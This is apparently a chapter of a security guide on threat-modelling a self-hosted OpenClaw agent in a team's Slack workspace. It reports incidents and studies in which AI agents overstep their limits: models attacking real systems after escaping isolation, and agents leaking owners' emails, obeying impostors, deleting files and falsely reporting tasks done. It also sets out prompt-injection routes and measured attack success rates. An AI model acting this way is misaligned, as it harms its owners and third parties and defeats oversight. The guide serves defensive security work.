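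Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own models in July. It searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. The false assumption had therefore lasted about six months. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have discovered the error sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests or by reading the logs more thoroughly.

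Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour also changed. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they had acted recklessly. One had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic still believes that isolating the models as intended would have prevented all four incidents. But the failure of isolation doesn't fully explain their behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one of the same models took unauthorised actions in a British government test that had deliberately given it internet access.

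These models were following instructions to attack something, and they ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do such things. The mistake about the network could happen much more easily. One member of the example team might believe that the company's firewall blocks outgoing traffic from the server, while the people who run the firewall have never heard of the server. A test from inside the agent's environment, using an outside address that the team controls, would show within a minute whether the traffic is blocked. The team should repeat the test after each upgrade, because a change of settings can reopen the connection.

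### The example team's assumptions

The team decides to rule out four outcomes:

- Someone outside the team causes a change to the code repository.
- Anyone obtains the repository token or the cloud key through the agent.
- The agent reveals one sender's private messages to another.
- The agent deletes or changes files that no team member asked it to touch.

It then writes down what it would like to assume and compares each entry with the agent as installed.

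| Assumption | On day one |
|---|---|
| The 12 team members are the only operators. | Unchecked. Nobody has listed who can get the gateway's token or log in to the server. |
| Every sender may use everything the agent can do. | **False.** The gateway accepts 138 people from outside the team, including 9 guests. |
| Only operators can change the settings and memory files. | **False.** The agent can change them, and any sender can ask it to run a command. |
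| Each Slack account belongs to the person it names. | Probably true, but of little help while the gateway accepts every account. |
| A team member has read every plugin and skill. | Unchecked. |
| No ruled-out outcome depends on the model refusing a request. | **False.** The token can change the code, and only the model's judgement would stop a guest from using it. |
| The provider may see everything the agent reads. | Unchecked. Nobody has read the terms or asked the rest of the company. |
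| Commands can't reach the server's own files and credentials. | **False.** The sandbox is off. |
| The four outcomes cover everything the company needs to prevent. | Unchecked. The team drew up the list alone. |

If the agent accepted messages only from the 12 team members, the assumption about senders would be true. The other three false assumptions would remain so, because any member could still ask the agent to read a web page that a stranger wrote.

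## Listing what the agent can reach

The example team knows that its agent holds a repository token and a cloud key, because a colleague deliberately put them on the server. It hasn't yet looked for access that nobody meant to give the agent. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact with its tools, credentials and network access. The team needs to list all of this before it can work out what a guest or a web page could make the agent do.

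### Making the inventory

The team first draws the data flows, with a box for each party or program that holds data and an arrow wherever data moves between them. The example needs boxes for the senders, Slack, the gateway, the server's disk, the model provider, the code repository, the cloud account and the web. Each arrow needs a direction. When the agent fetches a web page, the address it sends out could leak information, and the stranger's text it gets back could contain an injection.

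The team then draws a line across each arrow that crosses a trust boundary. One of these arrows runs from Slack to the gateway and carries messages from 138 people outside the team. Another runs from the gateway to the model provider.

The team should next list the tools available in the running agent, and do so for each kind of conversation, because the tools may differ. An unofficial copy of OpenClaw's *Tools* groups the built-in ones into running commands, files, sessions, memory, the web, the browser, automation, messaging and paired devices, and plugins can add more. The same applies to Hermes Agent, because operators can choose its tools per platform, session or task, according to Nous Research's *Toolsets Reference*.

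The list of credentials is usually longer than expected. The gateway also needs a token for Slack and a key for the model provider, so the example server holds at least four credentials, not two. In February, Huang described OpenClaw keeping access tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted files. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, an earlier version of the project's threat model, rates the remaining risk of token theft as high for this reason, and the maintainers still recommend encrypting stored tokens. Huang also notes that the agent's browser profiles can hold cookies and saved logins. An operator can easily miss a logged-in browser, because it works as a credential without appearing in any settings file.

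Finally, the team records what each tool can do with each credential and network route. Five tools, four credentials and two routes (the internet and the company's network) make 40 combinations, but most drop out quickly. The web-fetching tool, for example, has no use for the repository token. These entries matter most, including some that need no stored credential:

| Tool | Credential | Route | What the agent can do |
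|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | Repository token | Internet | Change the company's code |
| Run commands | Cloud key | Internet | Read whatever the key covers |
| Run commands | The gateway's own account | None | Read transcripts and credentials; change settings, memory and other files |
| Run commands | None | Company network | Use internal services that accept any machine on the network |
| Fetch web pages | None | Internet | Read public pages; send out information in the address it requests |
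| Send messages | Slack token | Internet | Post under the agent's name |
| Schedule jobs | Any of the above | Any of the above | Do any of these later, with nobody watching |

The entry about internal services may take the most work. The team will probably have to ask the people who run the network, and even they may not know every service that lets machines inside the building connect without a login.

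### What a shell adds to the tool list

Running commands is one entry in a list of tools, but it accounts for more than half of the table. A shell can start any program on the host, and that program can use any credential the account can read. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers list protection against requests to internal addresses for the web-fetching tool, but a program that the agent starts from the shell makes its own connections without going through that tool.

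*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how little a tool list reveals about what an agent can do. It listed 599 outcomes, such as reading stored credentials and deleting files outside the agent's working folder, and checked which ones three coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations. For each outcome, it also looked for the smallest group of participants that could achieve it, counting the agent, the user who approves requests and any second model that reviews them.

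OpenCode, one of the three, has a planning mode that stops the main agent from using its ordinary editing tool. But the agent keeps its shell, so it could still achieve the same 537 outcomes (89.6%) as in building mode, each without anyone else's involvement. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and the number of outcomes its agent could achieve fell from 552 to 76.

Codex, the third agent, could achieve 597 outcomes when it had to ask for approval and 599 when it had full access. Requiring approval barely changed its reach, but it did change how many participants an outcome required. When Codex had to ask, it could achieve 318 outcomes alone and needed the user for the other 279, an average of about 1.47 participants per outcome, counting Codex itself. With full access, it could achieve all 599 alone.

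Chen and colleagues didn't test OpenClaw, and they gave every outcome equal weight, so the percentages don't measure danger. The totals are also minimums, since a route they missed could only add outcomes. But their method suits a small team. The example team can write down an outcome, such as "the code in the repository changes", and ask who has to take part for it to happen. With the sandbox off and no approvals, only the agent does. Adding agents with the same permissions wouldn't change that, because each would only be another way to get the same result.

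### OpenClaw's threat model for its platform

OpenClaw's maintainers have already done some of this work in a threat model that uses MITRE ATLAS and divides the platform at five trust boundaries. The table compares the protections the model lists with the example team's installation.

| Boundary | Protections listed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Pairing, allowlists, gateway authentication | The agent accepts all 150 workspace members |
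| Session isolation | A session key for each agent, channel and person; tool policies; transcripts | All direct messages share one session |
| Tool execution | Sandbox or command approvals; blocking of internal addresses | No sandbox and no approvals |
| External content | Markers around fetched text and a security notice | Present, but the model has to respect them |
| Supply chain | Scans and reviews of skills on ClawHub | Nobody has checked the installed skills |

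Six data flows connect these parts. Messages go from the channel to the gateway and on to the agent. The agent calls tools, requests web pages and sends replies to the channel, and skills arrive from ClawHub. The list has no separate flow for the tool results and web pages that come back to the agent, although the boundary for external content covers some of that text. It also leaves out the model provider, the notes the agent writes to memory and the traffic between sessions. The example team needs all four in its own drawing, because private data goes out to the provider, and text from strangers can arrive or persist through the other three.

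The threats themselves fall under eight ATLAS tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. There are 22 in all, and the maintainers rank 13 of them by likelihood and impact. Three get the top priority:

- direct prompt injection (high likelihood, critical impact)
- malicious skills (high likelihood, critical impact)
- theft of credentials by a skill (medium likelihood, critical impact)

Indirect prompt injection comes one level lower, with both likelihood and impact rated high.

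The ranking doesn't follow a fixed formula. Running unauthorised commands and stealing credentials both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the maintainers rate the overall risk as high for unauthorised commands and critical for credential theft. The threat model doesn't explain why. Nine threats have no rank. One is the manipulation of a tool's arguments through prompt injection, which OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* describes as leaving a high remaining risk. The protection listed against it, approval for dangerous commands, is off by default.

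Likelihood also depends on who is attacking. For direct injection, the maintainers cite a 2026 public contest in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They add that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 80% of the time, even against the best defences. Both models are now old, but the gap between these figures is a good reason for a team to estimate likelihood for its own senders instead of copying a "high" or "medium" rating.

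The threat model's main strengths are its broad coverage and its record, in the pages on particular tactics, of what each protection leaves unsolved. A team of 12 would be unlikely to think of all 22 threats by itself. The model covers skills as a supply chain as well as a feature, and the maintainers acknowledge that an installed skill runs with the agent's own privileges, without a sandbox.

Besides adding its own credentials, senders and settings, the team may find that some attacks are easier than in the general model. One of the maintainers' three example attack chains goes from prompt injection, through a bypass of command approval, to running commands. The example agent has no approval step, so an attacker wouldn't need the bypass. Readers can't use the document's version number to judge how current it is, because OpenClaw published it as "1.0-draft" in February and has kept that label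 through later changes to the text.

### Other people's conversations and other chat services

OpenClaw includes session tools that let an agent list, read, search and message other conversations. Someone asking the agent about failed tests in Slack has little reason to expect this, and an operator may easily leave these tools out of the inventory.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes four settings for how far these tools reach:

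- `self` covers only the current conversation.
- `tree` adds the conversations that the current one has started.
- `agent` covers every conversation of the same agent, including those with other people.
- `all` covers every conversation on the gateway and is the default.

OpenClaw's *fix(security): scope session tools and webhook secret fallback*, an earlier code change, explains that the maintainers chose May's narrower default because transcripts can contain sensitive data. By September the default was `agent`, and version 2026.9.2 changed it to `all`. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn that upgrading widens access wherever an operator had not specified the setting, though explicit restrictions still apply.

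The warning is for gateways with several agents. The example team has only one, so `agent` and `all` both let a conversation with a guest reach the transcripts of conversations with developers. Even `tree` would help less than its description suggests. By default, every direct message goes to the agent's main session, and `tree` has an exception that lets that session reach all of the agent's conversations. Only `self` has no such exception.

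Two other measures offer less protection than they appear to. Giving each sender a separate session doesn't restrict the session tools. Sandboxing a conversation lets it reach only conversations it has started, but conversations outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. The transcripts are also files on the server, so an agent with an unrestricted shell can read them even if the operator removes the session tools.

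By default, OpenClaw lets an agent with the messaging tool post to other conversations and other chat services. In the project's early months, Clawdbot's *docs* described the opposite default for chat services, under which an agent working in Telegram couldn't post to Discord unless the operator allowed it. For the example team, a direct message from a guest could lead to a post in a developers' channel. If somebody later connects Telegram to reach the agent from their phone, the agent can also post from Slack conversations to Telegram, without any change to the Slack settings.

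Agents can cooperate with less access than this. Sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can message each other without any setup. According to Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*, only text that one session writes for another passes between them, not history or files. A session could still include something private in a message, but the recipient can't browse the sender's transcript.

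### Tests for dangerous combinations

Some abilities are fairly harmless alone and dangerous together. Three ideas help a team find such combinations in its inventory.

The oldest is the confused deputy, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. His example was a compiler with permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request and overwrote the billing records.

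The example agent is in the same position. A guest has no access to the repository, but the agent does, and the repository only checks that the agent's token is valid. The test is therefore whether the agent may do anything that the person asking may not. Hardy's remedy was for the requester to hand over the permission along with the request, so that the program never uses its own permissions. OpenClaw instead gives all accepted senders the same permissions. Hardy's remedy would also only partly protect against injected content. If a developer asks the agent to read a web page, the request comes with a developer's permissions, which may include changing the code. The remedy would protect the repository only if the developer handed over just the permissions needed to read the page.

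*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then use the content to make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Willison stresses that many actions count as communication, including loading an image or offering a link for someone to click. A single tool can meet all three conditions. For example, one GitHub integration could read public issues that anyone might have written, open private repositories and publish changes.

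The example agent has all three. Removing any one of them would block this route to theft, which makes the test quick and practical, but the test covers only theft. An agent with no private data and no way to send anything out could still delete a project's files if it followed instructions on a web page.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes further. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

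- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Changing state includes deleting files, so the rule covers some of the damage that Willison's test leaves out. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders (giving up A), working without real private data (giving up B), or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked it (giving up C).

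Meta says the rule is no substitute for limiting privileges and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves everything. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

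mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on the rule, raises two practical problems. An inbox contains both spam and private mail, so a team can't easily decide which parts of it count as A and which as B. It is also unclear whether C includes changes to the agent's own memory. For a self-hosted agent it should, because a note saved in one session can affect another, so two sessions may each satisfy the rule while the agent as a whole doesn't. OpenClaw's session tools cause the same problem because, by default, a conversation about a public web page can reach a transcript full of private messages.

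The example team could give up A by accepting messages only from its own members and turning off web access, but it wants the agent to look up error messages online. Giving up B would mean removing the token, the key and access to the transcripts. Giving up C is difficult for an agent that answers in Slack, because any reply in a channel that a guest can see sends information outside the company.

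An agent needs a closer look if it fails any of these three tests, but it may still be able to cause an outcome the team has decided is unacceptable even if it passes them all.

### Five outcomes and four sources

An inventory with dozens of entries is too long to use in a discussion, so the team groups the possible harm into five outcomes:

- **Disclosing data** includes revealing a credential, a file or somebody else's conversation.
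- **Altering or destroying data** covers the code, the server's files and anything else the agent can write to.
- **Acting in someone's name** means sending a message or making a commitment that other people will attribute to the team or one of its members.
- **Changing the agent's later behaviour** means altering its memory, instruction files, skills, scheduled jobs or settings. MITRE (2026) describes a case in which injected text planted lasting instructions in OpenClaw's later prompts.
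- **Exhausting money or service** includes running up the model bill or keeping the agent too busy to answer.

The money an agent can spend is easy to overlook because it isn't in any file. An OpenClaw conversation can have five ordinary sub-agents active at once, with no time limit by default. The newer Swarm feature, on by default since September, allows 32 helpers at a time and 200 over the life of a group. Each running helper makes its own model calls. The maintainers still list limits on each sender's requests as something to add.

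The team then matches these outcomes to four sources: team members, other staff, guests and injected content. An outcome's source is whoever wrote the text that led to it. If a developer asks for a summary of a web page and text on the page causes the agent to leak a file, the leak belongs under injected content. If the agent deletes a file by mistake while working for that developer, the deletion belongs under team members.

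| Source | Disclosing data | Altering or destroying data | Acting in someone's name | Changing later behaviour | Exhausting money or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team member | | | | | |
| Other staff | | | | | |
| Guest | | | | | |
| Injected content | | | | | |

For each of the 20 cells, the team needs to record whether the outcome is possible, which inventory entry makes it possible, and what would stop it. "Unknown" is acceptable at this stage, but "the model would refuse" doesn't count as a safeguard.

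The empty grid already shows a gap in the team's earlier work. The four outcomes the team ruled out all involve disclosing or altering data, so they apply only to the first two columns. The team hasn't decided whether a guest may make the agent post in a developer's name, leave a note in its memory or spend several hundred dollars overnight. It has to settle the remaining 12 cells with the people who would be responsible for the damage, including whoever pays the model bill.

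## What people who can message the agent can make it do

OpenClaw's maintainers think most failures come from an agent simply doing what someone's message asked. Their May 2026 guidance specifically warns that a Slack workspace where everyone can message the agent is a real risk, and the example team has set one up.

Four kinds of sender can cause trouble:

- An authorised and careless sender means no harm but asks for something that turns out badly.
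- An authorised and hostile sender sets out to misuse the agent.
- An impostor pretends to be someone with more authority, usually the operator.
- An unknown sender is a stranger whom nobody has approved.

"Authorised" means only that the gateway accepts the person's messages. In the example, all 150 workspace members are authorised, so nobody who can message the agent counts as unknown. That would change if the team connected Telegram and let anyone who found the agent's account message it.

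### Careless senders

A harmless request can go wrong if the agent uses another person's access to carry it out. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that serve many people from one shared memory, which they filled with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. When an agent looked up notes for a task, it found someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed, but it rarely used one. A DeepSeek model acted in the wrong account in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

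The results were much worse when the memory lacked the requester's login and presented another person's login as the requester's. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, then used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. One agent bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks. Because So and colleagues designed this test to be difficult, the percentages don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. A simple remedy, naming the owner in each note, reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, although the agents completed slightly fewer tasks. The example team should name the owner in each note as soon as two developers give the agent their personal logins.

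*μ-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in voice agents that several people share. In about 22–72% of the episodes that involved tools, the agents called tools under the wrong person's identity or for actions the speaker wasn't allowed to take. The agents still completed the task in many of these episodes, so a team that checks only the result would miss the error.

### A laboratory study with hostile senders

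Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them (*Agents of Chaos*, February 2026). Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, a Discord connection, an email account and an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights. The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but most of the hostile requests came from other people.

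The agents did most of what these non-owners asked, even when the owner had never mentioned them. They listed directories, moved files and disclosed their contents. One agent gave a researcher a file of 124 email records, with senders and subject lines, and then the text of nine emails unrelated to that researcher. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in one of its owner's emails. It then supplied the whole email on request, including the number, bank details and medical information.

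A third case began when a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the email software, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The paper's discussion describes this as deleting the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the loss.

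A researcher impersonated the agent's owner on Discord by taking the owner's display name. The agent noticed that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, however, it had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative access. In a later test, an impostor got the agent to send a false accusation to its whole mailing list.

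Some tests used up resources. Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost only 60 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million. A request to monitor a file had a more lasting effect, because the agent started two background programs that would never stop and then announced that it had finished. In another test, about ten large attachments put a mail server out of action, and the agents hadn't warned their owner about the growing storage use.

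Two researchers influenced an agent's behaviour beyond a single request. One got it to save a link to rules that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher changed the rules, the agent removed people from the Discord server and tried to make other agents shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to. The other researcher had a real grievance, because the agent had published six people's names without their consent. Under pressure from this researcher, the agent deleted names from its memory, stopped answering other users and agreed to leave the server. A message from its owner made it stay.

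The other two of the eleven cases involved no hostile sender. In one, Moonshot AI's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, and in the other, an agent taught a second agent to download research papers.

### What the agents refused to do

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents resisted, at least in part. One agent refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, even when a researcher encoded them or put them in an image. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email. The agent that had disclosed the Social Security number wouldn't alter the stored email, although it had the access to do so.

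Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, and a real thief would have given the same reassurance. In the fifth case, one agent moved a file for a researcher, and another warned it that the request looked like social engineering. The first then decided to stop granting such requests.

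The refusals seem to depend on how suspicious a request looks. Unlike forging an address, listing recent emails looks like office work, even when the person asking has no right to see them. Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents cannot reliably represent whom they serve and what they owe others, so they tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or insistent. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) supports the point about appearances. In more than 1,200 rounds of attacks, agents often treated attempts to map a system as ordinary troubleshooting.

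### How far the study's results apply

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They left some failed attempts out of the paper, and several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so readers can't calculate a success rate. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark that measures failure rates, treats their study as a source of failure types.

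The researchers deliberately used loose settings, and the software was at an early stage. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through. An operator with a sandbox and a short allowlist could reasonably discount many of the results, but the example team can't because its settings are almost as loose.

The study is also a poor basis for choosing a model. Most of the worst outcomes involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but those agents had different owners and worked on a different Discord server from the Claude agents. The researchers didn't run the same tests on both.

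### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study directly with newer models. The closest test is *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which ran OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Codex with seven newer models. In each of its 208 scenarios, an agent works for one person among several and holds information that some of the others shouldn't receive. A hostile participant tries to get it.

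The agent on OpenClaw disclosed protected information in 29% of scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 83% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. A quarter of the scenarios relied on direct messages, including false claims of permission or identity. In those scenarios, OpenClaw's disclosure rate ranged from 25% with Qwen 3.8 Max to 85% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. But 12 of the 13 combinations of software and model completed more than 85% of the legitimate tasks, so an operator who tried only ordinary work would probably have been satisfied with nearly all the combinations.

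With the same model, Hermes Agent's rate of disclosing protected information was 13 to 39 percentage points higher than OpenClaw's. An instruction to respect the boundaries between groups reduced DeepSeek's disclosure rate on OpenClaw from 83% to 59%, but the rate on Hermes Agent stayed at 96%. Even after an announcement that someone had just left a group, the average rate across all 13 combinations was 47%. When a colleague leaves the example team, the operator should therefore remove that person's access rather than rely on telling the agent about the departure.

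All of these scenarios include an attack, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. Because Chen, Dong and colleagues tested no Claude or Kimi model, their results can't show whether the two model families in the earlier study have improved. The results do show that the problem wasn't limited to early 2026 or to those two families.

### How OpenClaw decides whom to accept

OpenClaw has four policies for direct messages. The usual default is `pairing`. An operator can instead choose `allowlist`, which rejects strangers without offering them a pairing code; `open`, which accepts everyone; or `disabled`, which turns direct messages off. To make an agent public, an operator has to choose `open` and add a wildcard to the list of allowed senders, so this is hard to do by accident.

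According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour, and each chat account connected to the gateway can have only three requests waiting. The code shows which account made the request, but the operator still has to find out who uses that account. Approval covers direct messages but not groups. Dismissing a request doesn't block the sender, who can ask again.

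OpenClaw has a role called command owner, which lets a person change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve commands. If nobody holds this role, approving a sender from the command line automatically gives it to that sender. In the web interface, granting the role is a separate choice. An operator who tests pairing with a guest's account could therefore give the guest control of the agent. Naming the owner during setup avoids this.

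When a group message arrives, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the gateway first checks whether it accepts group messages at all, then consults the allowlist, and finally checks whether the message mentions the agent. For Slack, the allowlist names channels, so the team needs to know who belongs to each allowed channel, including guests.

The mention requirement mostly prevents accidents, because an accepted sender can get past it by mentioning the agent. In Slack, replying to the agent or posting in a thread it has joined also counts as a mention, unless the operator changes those settings. The gateway may also keep messages that don't mention the agent and use them as background for a later request, so their text can still reach the model.

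Accepted senders generally share the same permissions, but in groups an operator can give some senders fewer tools than others. OpenClaw chooses the tools based on who sent the current message. If a developer asks the agent to summarise a discussion, the agent has the developer's tools, even if a guest wrote half of the discussion.

People who can message the agent may also be able to approve its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code uses pairing codes and an allowlist for Telegram and Discord. If the connection relays permission requests, anyone on that list can approve or refuse a tool call. OpenClaw separates chat access from command ownership, except for that first approval on the command line.

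| Control | Careless sender | Hostile sender | Impostor | Unknown sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | No effect once accepted | No effect once accepted | Helps if the operator checks who is asking | Blocks direct messages until approval |
| Allowlist of account IDs | No effect once accepted | No effect once accepted | Blocks outsiders who copy an allowed name | Blocks them |
| Allowlist of display names | No effect once accepted | No effect once accepted | Can let them in | Blocks them unless their name matches |
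| Mention requirement | Prevents some accidental requests | No effect | No effect | No effect by itself |
| Open access | No effect | No effect | No effect | Lets them in |

An impostor who is already an accepted sender is harder to stop. If a guest claims to be a developer, the gateway still identifies the account that sent the message, but the model may treat the claim as true. The claim doesn't give the guest the command owner's special tools, but on the example server the guest doesn't need them, because every accepted sender can already ask for a shell command.

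### Allowlists that matched the wrong person

OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.13 could match Telegram senders to allowlist entries by username, according to *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. If someone on the allowlist gave up their username, whoever took it next could inherit their access. OpenClaw now requires numeric sender IDs for Telegram, and its audit command warns about old allowlist entries that contain names.

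The same mistake affected other chat services. OSV's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* says a Slack user could match someone else's allowlist entry by changing their display name, and lists 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with a fix. OSV's *Duplicate Advisory* describes the equivalent fault in Discord support before version 2026.5.7. The database withdrew that advisory only because another one already covered the fault. GitLab's *Matrix allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) reports the same mistake in support for Matrix, an open chat network. According to VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, the mistake appeared in five more integrations after the Telegram fix because each handled its allowlist separately.

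These faults matter most to an operator who relies on an allowlist to limit who can use the agent. The example team accepts everyone, so an impostor gains little by getting past its allowlist. If the team later restricts the agent to 12 people, it should run a version that includes the fixes. It should also test each chat service separately, because the allowlist may work in Telegram but fail in Slack.

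### The sender rows of the grid

On day one, every sender can use all the agent's tools, so all 15 combinations of sender and outcome are possible. The published cases help the team judge how seriously to take each combination.

The precedents for other staff and guests come from Shapira and colleagues. Their paper lists each author's affiliation, so researchers from the university that ran the laboratory roughly stand in for other staff, and independent researchers for guests. "Inferred" marks cases where the paper doesn't identify the participant. Impersonation is listed in the column for the person who actually sent the message.

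| Outcome | Team member | Other staff | Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing data | So and colleagues: agents working for one user read another user's mail | A university researcher obtained the contents of files | An independent researcher obtained 124 email records and nine emails |
| Altering or destroying data | Ying and colleagues: OpenClaw deleted its user's inbox | A university researcher's request led an agent to wipe its email setup | Inferred: an impostor got an agent to delete its memory and instruction files |
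| Acting in someone's name | So and colleagues: an agent bought earbuds with another user's card | A university researcher, posing as the owner, had a false accusation sent to a mailing list | An independent researcher's document led an agent to email another agent and try to make it shut down |
| Changing later behaviour | Jha and colleagues: an agent saved instructions for getting round a network block | A university researcher got names deleted from an agent's memory | An independent researcher kept control of rules that an agent had linked in its memory |
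| Exhausting money or service | Jha and colleagues: the model provider blocked an account after an ordinary task | A university researcher put a mail server out of action | Inferred: two agents answered each other for nine days |

The column for team members relies on evidence from several programs, and only the deleted-inbox incident involved OpenClaw. None of the 15 precedents involves a company's code, so the claim that a guest could change the repository is an inference, though a small one given the team's settings.

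Restricting the agent to the 12 team members would not remove the risks listed in their column, because none of the precedents in that column required a hostile sender.

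## What text the agent reads can make it do, at once and later

Suppose the example team reduces the number of people who can message the agent from 150 to its own 12 members. A developer asks the agent to look up an error message, the agent opens a forum page, and a stranger's text enters the model's input alongside the developer's question. The gateway has worked correctly, because the developer is an allowed sender.

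### How outside text gets in

The team can list the routes in the same way as it listed tools and credentials.

| Route | Who may have written the text | Does an allowlist of senders filter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and search results | Anyone | No |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | No |
| Documents and repository files | Their authors, including outside contributors | No |
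| Logs and command output | The team's programs, and anyone whose input they record | No |
| Text pasted into a request | Whoever wrote it first | No, it counts as the sender's own |
| Quoted messages and thread history | Anyone in the channel | Only if the operator changes a setting |
| Automatic notices from other services | Those services and their users | No |
| Skills | Their publishers | No |
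| The agent's own notes | The agent, drawing on any of the above | No |

Logs are easy to misjudge because the team's own server writes them, but outsiders can supply some of the text. A web server's log records requests from strangers, and a test log can repeat text from a library that someone else maintains. OpenClaw's maintainers likewise tell operators to treat automatic notices as untrusted, even when they come from a system the operator controls, because that system may be passing on mail, documents or web content.

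When a developer pastes 80 lines of an error report into Slack, the gateway can identify the account that sent the message but not which lines the developer wrote. Models vary in how they handle pasted text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where that model behaves differently from its predecessor and developers may need to adjust their prompts.

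OpenClaw puts markers around text from outside so that the model can tell it from a request. It also removes the special strings that many open-weight models use to show where one speaker's turn ends and another begins. Some self-hosted model servers treat these strings as genuine wherever they appear, so text on a web page could pass as the operator's. Removing the strings prevents this, but text on a page may still persuade the model in ordinary English. Operators can turn the markers off for Gmail, automatic notices and scheduled jobs, though the maintainers recommend doing so only briefly, for debugging.

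### Who may start the agent and whose text it sees

OpenClaw's maintainers distinguish *trigger authorisation* from *context visibility*. Trigger authorisation determines who can start the agent, and it covers pairing, allowlists and the mention requirement. Context visibility determines whose text comes along with the request, such as the message someone replied to or the earlier part of a thread. An operator can set it for each channel or conversation:

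- `all` passes everything to the model and is the default.
- `allowlist` keeps only text from people who pass the allowlist checks.
- `allowlist_quote` does the same but also keeps one message that the sender explicitly quoted.

For example, a guest describes a fault in a project channel, and a developer replies to that message and asks the agent to investigate. Under `all`, the model receives the guest's message and the rest of the thread. Under `allowlist`, it doesn't receive the guest's text, so it can't investigate the fault. Under `allowlist_quote`, it receives the guest's message because the developer replied to it, so it can investigate, but that message could contain an injection.

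On day one, none of these values would change anything for the example team, because all 150 members pass the checks. The setting becomes useful once the team has a short allowlist, but it still covers only text from the chat service, because a web page has no sender for the gateway to look up.

### How often injected content works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives unusually detailed results from several tests in which a model encountered planted instructions while working on a task. The table shows the results obtained without Anthropic's additional filters against injection.

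| Task | The attacks | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 37 scenarios | Fixed, from public contests | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Web browser, 110 scenarios | Fixed, developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 9% |
| Controlling a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | From an attacker program trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 14% |
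| Coding, 40 scenarios | From an attacker program trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 78% |
| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | From a stronger version of that program | 200 | 56.87% | 95% |

In the first row, the last column is the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

The same model therefore has a failure rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on the task and how well the attacker has prepared. The security company Gray Swan ran the first test with a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks, and it also built the attacker program used in the last three. Anthropic cautions that fixed collections can give false reassurance, because a model may resist known attacks but fail against new ones.

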